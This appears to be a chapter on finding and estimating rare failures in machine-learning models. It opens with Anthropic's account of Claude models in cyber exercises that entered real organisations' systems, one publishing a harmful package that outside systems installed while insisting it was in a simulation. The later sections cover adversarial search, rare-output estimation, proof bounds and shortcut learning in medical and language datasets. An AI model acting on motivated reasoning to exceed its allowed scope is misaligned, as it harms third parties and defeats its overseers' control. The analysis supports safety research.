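Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disclosed three serious incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September 2026 it added a fourth and published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each case, a Claude model was doing a security exercise that required it to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access, and it entered the systems of real organisations.

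Anthropic is most concerned about the incident with Claude Mythos 5. The model published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept calling its surroundings a simulation. In July, Anthropic believed these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

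One reason is that the model could recognise evidence of a real system when it saw that evidence alone. Anthropic took the results the model had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly stated this in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

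Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with changes. In replays from just before the model committed to its plan, it said the target might be real about 11% of the time, and 88% when given stronger evidence of a real system. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence. It gave up the plan only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

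Other models misjudged their situation differently. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed copy of it. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but in replays from that point it stopped only 5.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the target was reachable and had almost the same name as the fictional company.

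Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated behaviour this severe. None of its security exercises had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the setting was real or simulated. Anthropic has not found a single cause, but it suspects that training on many simulated tasks made the model too ready to assume it was in a simulation. It also suspects that cheating learned on flawed training tasks can lead to wider misbehaviour.

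Anthropic faced a problem similar to the one D'Amour and colleagues studied when it trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot succeed. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable, a decision it now calls a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where ten is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The two original versions differed in their training tasks as well as by chance, but here too the available tests had not clearly separated them.

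Researchers at Anthropic looked for mismatches between the model's words and its activations. One tool turns activations into written descriptions. Of 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, 44 had a description suggesting that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. Using a second tool, the researchers found slightly more signs of uncertainty when the model called its environment simulated than in comparable passages. Anthropic regards both results as inconclusive, partly because the first tool can produce false descriptions.

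The interpretability tools may be accurate, but they read activations produced during the incident. They might give a warning while a model is working, but to use them before release, Anthropic would have needed a test that resembled the incident, and such a test would probably have exposed the behaviour without them. When Anthropic later built a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. That rate may overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the test was designed to provoke misbehaviour and the model correctly called it a simulation.

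### Rare inputs, new combinations and opponents

These failures call for different kinds of search. Some come from inputs that are rare in the source of the tests but do occur there. Pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk are rare per mile driven, for example, but a car that drives far enough in a city will meet them. More tests from the same source will eventually find such a failure, and the rule of three estimates how many tests are needed.

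Training and test data may never include some combinations of familiar features. Every CoinRun training level had a coin, but never in the middle of the level. Claude models had been exposed to both simulated exercises and real websites, but Anthropic's tests had not put real websites inside an exercise described as simulated. People can construct such cases deliberately, but there are too many to try them all. Twenty features that can each be present or absent have more than a million combinations, and someone must first decide which features to list.

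When an opponent chooses the inputs, it hardly matters how rare they are in ordinary use. Rings may almost never form in normal games of Go, but an adversary can try to build one in every game. It can also adapt when developers fix the weakness it was using. Tseng and colleagues found that discovering a new attack took more computation than training KataGo against a known one. Over their nine rounds of attack and defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to beat them.

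## Searching for untested failures and estimating how likely they are

Developers can attack their own model, as Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, before an opponent does. A successful search gives them an input to study and train on, but they learn little from a failed one, because a better search might have succeeded. Other methods estimate how often a model will fail, sometimes without finding any failures. Proof methods set an upper limit on failures for the inputs they cover. For all of these methods, someone must first define a failure precisely and choose which inputs to consider.

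### Searching for an input that fails

A search usually starts from an input x that the model handles correctly, and looks for the change δ that makes the answer as wrong as possible:

maximise L(y, f(x + δ)) over all δ in S

Here y is the right answer, L measures the error, and S is the set of permitted changes, for example those that alter no pixel by more than 1%. With white-box access, the search can follow the gradient. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the error, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, trims any change that falls outside S, and repeats.

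A colour photograph 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers. If the search changes each one slightly in the worst direction, the effects can add up to a wrong answer while the picture looks the same to a person. If S permits larger changes, the result often looks like coloured noise. *Understanding RL Vision*, an analysis of an agent that plays CoinRun, suggests why. The agent could rely on simple visual shortcuts, such as small arrangements of pixels. These work on the game's images, but a gradient search ranges over all possible images, where the shortcuts behave unpredictably. When the researchers used gradients to create images that would strongly activate parts of the network, most came out as featureless clouds of colour.

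Inputs found by searching for failures prove that a model can fail, but a car's camera would rarely if ever record one by accident. Training on them also gives limited protection, because a model trained to resist one search method generally gains little resistance to others (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*).

Researchers can find more natural failures by first looking at what the network's activations represent. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) presents a map of the features that InceptionV1, an image classifier, uses to recognise objects. The researchers made the map in four steps:

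1. They ran a million training photographs through the network and recorded the activations at one layer for one random patch of each photograph.
2. They placed the million lists of activations on a flat surface, using a program that keeps similar lists close together.
3. They laid a grid over the surface and averaged the lists in each cell.
4. For each cell, they generated an image that would produce roughly the average activations, and labelled it with the class those activations most support.

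Across the finished map, images of animal heads are followed by fur, then legs, bare ground, beaches and water. A person can also show only the activations that support one class and compare them with those that support another. At a middle layer, for example, windows support both "fireboat" and "streetcar", and water or buildings in the background help to tell the two apart.

If an irrelevant feature supports a class, researchers can test whether adding it to an image changes the classifier's answer. People could see from the map why adding a picture of a baseball changes the answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". The hardware vendor Exxact retells another case, in which the features that separated scuba divers from snorkellers looked like parts of a locomotive. The researchers guessed that pasting a piece of a train into a picture of a snorkeller would make the network answer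 "scuba diver".

These pictures are odd, but they are made from ordinary photographs, and a person can say in words what went wrong. Finding this failure didn't require anyone to suspect baseballs beforehand, as a stress test would have. However, the map contains only activations that occurred in the sampled photographs, so it can't show how the network would respond to a kind of image missing from the sample. A few successful guesses also don't establish how often a person reading such a map would guess right.

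*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* automates more of this work. An algorithm changes recognisable features of an image, rather than individual pixels, to try to fool the network. Researchers then use the results to guess which features the network wrongly associates with a class, and test each guess by pasting one natural image into another. They need this test because a generated image may fool the network for a different reason from the one a person sees in it.

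*Understanding RL Vision* looks for the causes of failures in an agent that acts over many steps. Its CoinRun agent failed about one level in 200. The researchers built a display that highlights the objects raising or lowering the agent's estimate of its chance of success, which usually let them work out why it had failed. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. The agent had no memory, so it acted as if the buzzsaw were gone and hit it when the buzzsaw reappeared. The display also revealed harmless mistakes, such as when the agent mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin and its estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

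To check their interpretation of the network, the researchers edited its parameters to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. If they had found the right feature, the agent should hit more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures barely changed. The researchers predicted this correctly, but only for an agent they had deliberately impaired, and they explained the original agent's failures only after seeing them.

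Their account was also incomplete. When they made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels because of buzzsaws, far more than the edited agent did with visible buzzsaws. The edited agent must therefore have had another way of detecting them that the display had not shown.

A further result suggests that the method works least well on networks that cope badly with new inputs, which are the ones people most need to understand. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two of them judged how many of each network's features they could interpret. With 100 training levels, agents completed fewer than 65% of new levels, and the judges could interpret between 4% and 53% of the features, depending on the agent and the judge. With 100,000 levels, agents completed over 99% of new levels, and the judges could interpret 70% to 96% of the features.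 The judgements were subjective, and the researchers offer them only as an illustration, so the pattern may not be general.

### Estimating the chance of a rare output

Finding one failure doesn't show how common such failures are. In low probability estimation, researchers start with a model, a distribution of inputs and an exact test for an unwanted output. They try to estimate the probability that an input drawn from that distribution produces the output, when this probability is too small to measure by counting failures. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion with 95% confidence would take about three billion tests without a failure.

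Wu and Hilton, working at the Alignment Research Center, used a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous output. They estimated how often a small language model, given random text, would choose that token to come next. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random text, including English words, Spanish words and scraps of computer code. Each target token had a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then gave each estimation method roughly 65,000 runs, too few to find the target token by simple counting in most cases.

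One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a new distribution that produces the output more often, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the original probability of an input and q(x) its probability under the new distribution. After n runs,

estimate = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the inputs that produced the output

Suppose a model gives the output only when a prompt contains a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million. If the sampler puts the word into half of its prompts, about half the runs produce the output. Each of those runs gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million, and the rest count as zero. The average over all the runs is then one in a million, which is the correct probability.

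Wu and Hilton tried two ways of finding which inputs the sampler should favour. The first uses gradients to score the possible tokens at each position separately. The second changes one token at a time and tends to keep changes that bring the model closer to producing the target output, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together. Both give an estimate of zero if they never find an input that produces that output.

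The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates how likely a failure is without finding an example of one. A language model's last step turns a list of activations into a score for every token, and the highest-scoring token is the output. Wu and Hilton recorded these activations for ordinary inputs and split each list into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and the other containing the rest. They then combined the first part from each input with the second part from every other, turning about 65,000 real lists into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial lists that would produce the target token. The calculation assumes that the two parts vary independently.

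Wu and Hilton compared the methods using a score that is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the score penalizes underestimates more heavily. The table shows the average scores over all eight kinds of text.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
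| Importance sampling, with combinations | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Extrapolation by recombining activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Extrapolation from a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| The same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, although none of the methods was very accurate. Recombining activations clearly beat the constant guess, but more samples improved it only up to a point. Wu and Hilton conclude that the assumption of independence limited its accuracy.

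They remain interested in activations because searching for inputs that cause a failure can be hopeless even when the failure's probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into an unpredictable string. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of that string's probability. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deliberately planted flaws provably escape any efficient test of a model's outputs.

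### Multiplying up to one in a hundred million

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tackle the same models and the same range of probabilities by breaking one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. Their method could reach it like this:

1. Start with 1,000 typical lists of activations. Score each by how far the target token is ahead of its strongest rival. At first nearly all the scores are negative, because the target is losing.
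2. Set a level that the best tenth of the lists reach. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Move each copy by small random steps, so that the copies differ. Reject any step that takes the score below the level, and favour activations that are plausible for ordinary inputs.
4. Set a higher level that a tenth of the new lists reach, and repeat until the level is zero, where the target wins.

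If this takes eight rounds, the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸

The method used eight sets of 1,000 lists, plus the small steps, whereas counting would need about 100 million inputs to expect a single success. But errors in the factors also multiply, so if every factor were really 0.12, the true probability would be 4.3 times the estimate.

A more serious weakness is in the third step. To decide which activations are plausible, Parulekar and Liu fit a smooth distribution to the activations of real inputs. The method explores that distribution far from most of the data, where the fit may be poor. It also never checks whether any real text would produce the activations it reaches. On random hexadecimal text, the method badly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens, which Parulekar and Liu traced to the fitted distribution.

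The better method depends on how much each kind of error matters. When the score weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method generally beat recombining activations, although the two tied on the two-layer model under one such score. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, recombining activations did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for a catastrophe might prefer overestimates, but they could be a problem for one who must investigate every alarm.

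Parulekar and Liu also found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which replaced zeros with small positive numbers. Developers couldn't do this for a real failure because they wouldn't know its true probability, so Wu and Hilton's ranking is less encouraging for practical use.

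These experiments all concern a single token, but harmful behaviour usually involves many. Dorman and colleagues estimate how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject it in a way that favours hard text. They then correct for this bias, as in importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe a study by Angell and colleagues (2026) that is closer to a safety test. For a fixed request, Angell and colleagues altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted those answers by their probability under the original model. This use of white-box access let them estimate a realistic kind of harm with far fewer samples than counting would need.

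Estimation could also help with inputs that differ from the test data. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution so broad that every input the model might receive in use has some chance of appearing. Developers could then check whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. However, a broader distribution makes the probabilities to be estimated smaller. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that the model couldn't satisfy it by accident.

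### Estimates without running any inputs

The Alignment Research Center has since tried to estimate a network's behaviour from its parameters alone. For example, a unit might compute 2a − b, where a averages 0.5, b averages 0.2, and both vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its output then averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, and anyone can calculate this without trying specific values of a and b. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of calculation to a whole network, layer by layer. They track averages and standard deviations, along with numbers that describe how the activations depart from a bell curve.

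They tested this on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by parameters and applies a fixed function. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, they estimated average outputs with roughly 10 to 100 times less error than random sampling using the same amount of computation. They also estimated the chance of an unusually high output, using about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. Even when that chance was about one in 570,000, their typical error was below 30% of the true probability, while random sampling would almost always have returned zero.

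But these networks were untrained, with random parameters, and training gives parameters a structure that the calculations don't account for. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network as part structure and part randomness, but leave this to future work. Depth is also a problem, since their most detailed calculation did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. The calculations also require a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for hospital patients or chatbot users.

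An example retold in 4o4-ai's *Competing with sampling* shows how knowing a system's structure might reduce the number of trials needed to estimate the chance of a rare failure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ random trials, but about three million trials for each condition would be enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them. This method requires knowing that the conditions are independent, and independence was a false assumption for the program versions that Knight and Leveson tested.

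Wu and colleagues conjecture that, given a record of how a network's parameters came about, reasoning about its mechanism can always match sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the eventual plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. This could remove a failure that never occurred in training. The work is still at an earlier stage, and the center's public contest to improve the estimates also uses random networks.

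### Proving a limit on failures

A simple kind of proof carries ranges through a network instead of averages. Consider a unit that computes ReLU(2a − b), where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Suppose a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Because the unit subtracts b, the output is lowest when a is smallest and b is largest:

lowest: 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5

highest: 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

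Both numbers are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and the output always lies in [0.5, 1.1]. These bounds hold for every allowed combination of a and b, which sampling could not guarantee. Repeating the calculation for every unit in every layer gives guaranteed bounds on the network's final output.

The ranges tend to become too wide as they pass through the layers. Suppose a second unit computes ReLU(2a + b), whose output lies in [0.9, 1.5], and the next layer subtracts the first unit's output from the second's. The terms in a cancel, so the true result is 2b, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. But the method keeps only the two units' ranges, so it must allow for the second unit being at its lowest while the first is at its highest, although that would require a to be 0.4 and 0.6 at once. It gives a range of −0.2 to 1.0, three times as wide as the true one. If every layer made the ranges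 three times too wide in this way, they would be about 59,000 times too wide after ten layers.

If safety required this result to be positive, the proof would fail even though the network was safe, so a failed proof doesn't show that the network is dangerous. Splitting the range of a in half and treating each half separately narrows the answer to between 0 and 0.8, and further splits narrow it more. But for a network with 100 inputs, halving every range would create 2¹⁰⁰ cases, too many for any computer to check one by one.

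Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that most work on proving properties of neural networks concerns small changes to a particular input. Such a proof can show that no small change to the pixels of one photograph will change the model's answer, but it doesn't cover a new kind of photograph. They wanted to bound a model's accuracy over all its possible inputs, and to keep the proof short by using an understanding of how the model works.

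The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has only about 8,300 parameters, and there are 16.8 million possible inputs. They found that the models work in two steps. First, an attention mechanism, which sets the weight each number gets, gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the one just below it. The model then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest dominates the answer.

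This understanding reduces the number of cases to check. The model's output depends on a weighted mixture of the numbers in its input. Gross and colleagues proved that if the model is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on the mixture. The simpler inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input (12, 50, 7, 31), they include (12, 50, 12, 31) and (7, 50, 7, 31). The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism, for example by grouping all sufficiently small numbers and assuming the worst case for the group.

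| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate one part of the network and bound the error crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

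Understanding the mechanism let the second proof use about four million times less compute than the first, with only a small loss of accuracy. For catastrophic failures, though, that loss is large. A bound of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers, while the models make about 13,000 on average. The proofs that use the least compute can be correct but too loose to be useful.

Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate picture of a model tended to give tighter bounds. A loose bound can therefore reveal a gap in an explanation that sounds convincing. The researchers had most trouble with small leftovers that no explanation covered. These did little harm when the model ran, but a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. When they simplified four matrices separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude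 larger than the real error.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) addresses another obstacle, which is that people had to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a network that describes the activations at many layers of a model using one shared list of features, and in principle researchers can turn any crosscoder into a proof. The proof bounds the error at each layer by

error at this layer ≤ K × error at the previous layer + new error

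where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and every layer adds 0.01, the bound exceeds 10 after ten layers. On a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the researchers obtained useful bounds for single layers, but the bound for the whole model was too loose to establish anything. They also trained crosscoders to rely more on one feature at a time, which reduces one source of error.

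Other researchers prove facts about one circuit, a small part of a network that does a particular job. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a circuit that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. To make this possible, the researchers replaced some of the model's attention mechanisms with short programs. Their proof covers 1,280 specified prompts and does not cover the rest of the network. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), circuit verification and proofs of accuracy still work only on small models.

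Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might drop the worst-case assumption and reason about how errors typically combine, as the Alignment Research Center does. This should give tighter estimates for larger networks, but an estimate of typical behaviour can't rule out a rare failure.

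## How models come to rely on flaws in their training data

The methods described so far look for inputs that a model answers wrongly. They are little help when the model gives right answers for a bad reason, as the blood-test classifier did, because nothing in the available data counts as a failure.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the data but is irrelevant to the task. In the startup's samples, for example, younger people were more likely to be healthy. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation and fails when the correlation no longer holds. Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

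### Why training prefers the background

Suppose developers want to train a network to tell cows from camels, and they collect 500 photographs of each. The network can learn two rules. One uses the background and is right for 95% of the photographs, because cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. The other uses the animal's shape and is right for 90%, because some of the animals are far away or partly hidden.

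| Photographs | Number | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 100% correct | 90% correct |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |

Training reduces the average error, and the background rule makes 50 errors where the shape rule makes 100. Combining the two rules doesn't help. If their errors are independent, the rules disagree on about 140 photographs, and the background rule is right on 95 of those. A model that has to pick one of the two answers does best by always following the background.

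The background rule also scores about 95% on a held-out test drawn from the same collection, so choosing the rule with the higher score would still be a mistake. Its accuracy falls to 50% on photographs where background and animal are unrelated, and to 0% where they never match. The shape rule's accuracy stays at 90% in every case.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the subgroup of examples where it does worst. It is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the shape rule, so it ranks the two rules in the opposite order from their average scores. But to calculate it, someone must already suspect that the background matters and label the photographs by background, and the small groups must contain enough examples. If the developers held back a fifth of these photographs, they would have only about five cows on sand, and one photograph would change the accuracy on that group by 20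 percentage points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways of correcting shortcuts and found that having so few examples in some groups made choosing between models unreliable.

A real network can also use the background for most photographs and memorise the 50 exceptions. This gives it a perfect score in training but doesn't help it classify a new photograph of a cow on a beach.

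### Rules that are easy to learn

The network learns the background rule here because that rule scores higher. But a network may learn a shortcut even when the intended rule would score just as well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small experiment. The researchers trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could separate them by shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position, and when the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance.

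Since the training pictures fitted all three rules, something about the network or the training procedure must have favoured position. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes it hard to use position. Geirhos and colleagues also point to the standard training procedure, which favours simple functions, and to the usual error measure for classification, which tends to make a network stop learning once it finds one simple feature that works.

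A feature that is easy for a network to use may not be the one a person would use. Image classifiers rely heavily on texture, so they label a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin "elephant". People tend to overlook such differences because they assume a model reached a right answer the way a person would. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a model with an ability if a shortcut would explain its score. They give the example of rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls until researchers controlled for the smell of the paint.

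### Where the flaws come from

Some spurious correlations come from how people collect data. Cows usually stand on grass, so most of the cow photographs people collect also show grass. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large and varied datasets contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

Other flaws come from the people who supply the answers a model is trained on. Amazon trained a hiring tool on earlier human decisions, and the tool preferred men. Removing applicants' names didn't help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

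Training data can also underrepresent or omit groups of people. Face recognition systems, for instance, have had high error rates for minority groups, which good average accuracy can hide. If a group is missing altogether, as healthy older men were from the blood-test data, the held-out test can't reveal the error.

Developers also create flaws when they merge collections. If one collection contains mostly sick patients and the other mostly healthy ones, a model can use any difference between the two, including the scanner or image compression, to predict the diagnosis.

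### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this kind of merger in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The records listed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

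They measured performance by the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The network also did worse on each of its own hospitals separately, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined score could be higher than either because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient. In a random pair of one image with pneumonia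 and one without, the rule ranks them correctly whenever the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, which happens 0.91 × 0.80, or about 73%, of the time. In about 25% of pairs, both images come from the same place, and the rule gets half of those right by chance. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86, which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the token wasn't necessary, since in a sample of NIH images most regions were enough on their own to identify the source.

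This doesn't prove that the pneumonia model relied on which hospital a patient came from, because the hospitals also differed in other ways. Indiana's patients were all outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's were too ill to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's positive labels also included cases where the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. To separate these explanations, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two sources. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the sources.

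| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on the held-out test. In Indiana, it scored lower with every uneven split than with the even one. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but together these results are strong evidence that the model was using the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

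An outside test set exposed that flaw, but the researchers found a related one within Mount Sinai only by looking through the images. They did this after a network had told emergency department scans from ward scans without a single error. The emergency department used a different make of scanner, and the archive stored its images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was less common there than on the wards (32.8% against 41.1%), so even a model built for one hospital could have used signs of the scanner to predict pneumonia.

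Testing a model on data from other hospitals can miss flaws that those hospitals' data share, as Zech and colleagues illustrate with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which shows up on the X-ray. A model that detects tubes would do well at any hospital that follows this practice, but it would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### COVID-19 detectors built from two collections

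In early 2020 researchers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so several teams took positive images from one collection and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the resulting models were recognising which collection an image came from. They copied the approach, combining 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 negative images from NIH. In such a dataset, every systematic difference between the collections predicts the diagnosis perfectly. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where they worked, explains that techniques for correcting weaker associations don't work here.

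DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset in which both the positive and the negative images came from the region of Valencia, Spain. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. The models had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The drop occurred even in models trained on the Valencia images, which came from a single region.

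The outside test showed that something was wrong, and explanation methods suggested what it was. Saliency maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the letters that mark left and right. The researchers then trained another network to redraw negative images to resemble positive ones. It changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, so a network can learn real signs of the disease from these data. But it also frequently changed these letters and the borders of the image.

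DeGrave and colleagues checked these clues by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's estimated probability that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The positive patient's estimate fell but stayed above 98%, so the marker wasn't the only feature the model used.

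Some shortcuts may have worked in the outside test too. In both datasets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, and a network could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They can't say exactly how much because they didn't measure every shortcut that might work in both datasets.

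These models probably did little direct harm. The Allen School quotes DeGrave's view that doctors rarely or never used them, since they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. One of the models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anyone there used it for patients. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcut learning was a major reason that a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models.

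Better curation can remove particular flaws. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check whether a single property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast, is enough to predict the diagnosis. They detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset made by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three came from BIMCV, the Valencian project that also supplied the positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' second dataset. A dataset may therefore pass both checks and still create shortcuts when merged with another.

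### Answering from one sentence of a pair

The flaw in the natural language inference datasets that Lee and colleagues cite came from the people who wrote them. To make SNLI, the largest of these datasets, researchers showed paid workers photo captions. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A model receives the caption and one of these sentences and has to classify the sentence as one of the three kinds.

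In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program on the written sentences alone, using single words and pairs of words. The task should be impossible without the captions, but the program scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored between 52% and 54%.

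The workers had saved effort in predictable ways. They often wrote false sentences by using "nobody" or "no", or by saying that someone was asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. They wrote sentences that might be true by adding a reason or a purpose, which made the sentences longer. They wrote true sentences by replacing details with general words such as "animal" or "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors".

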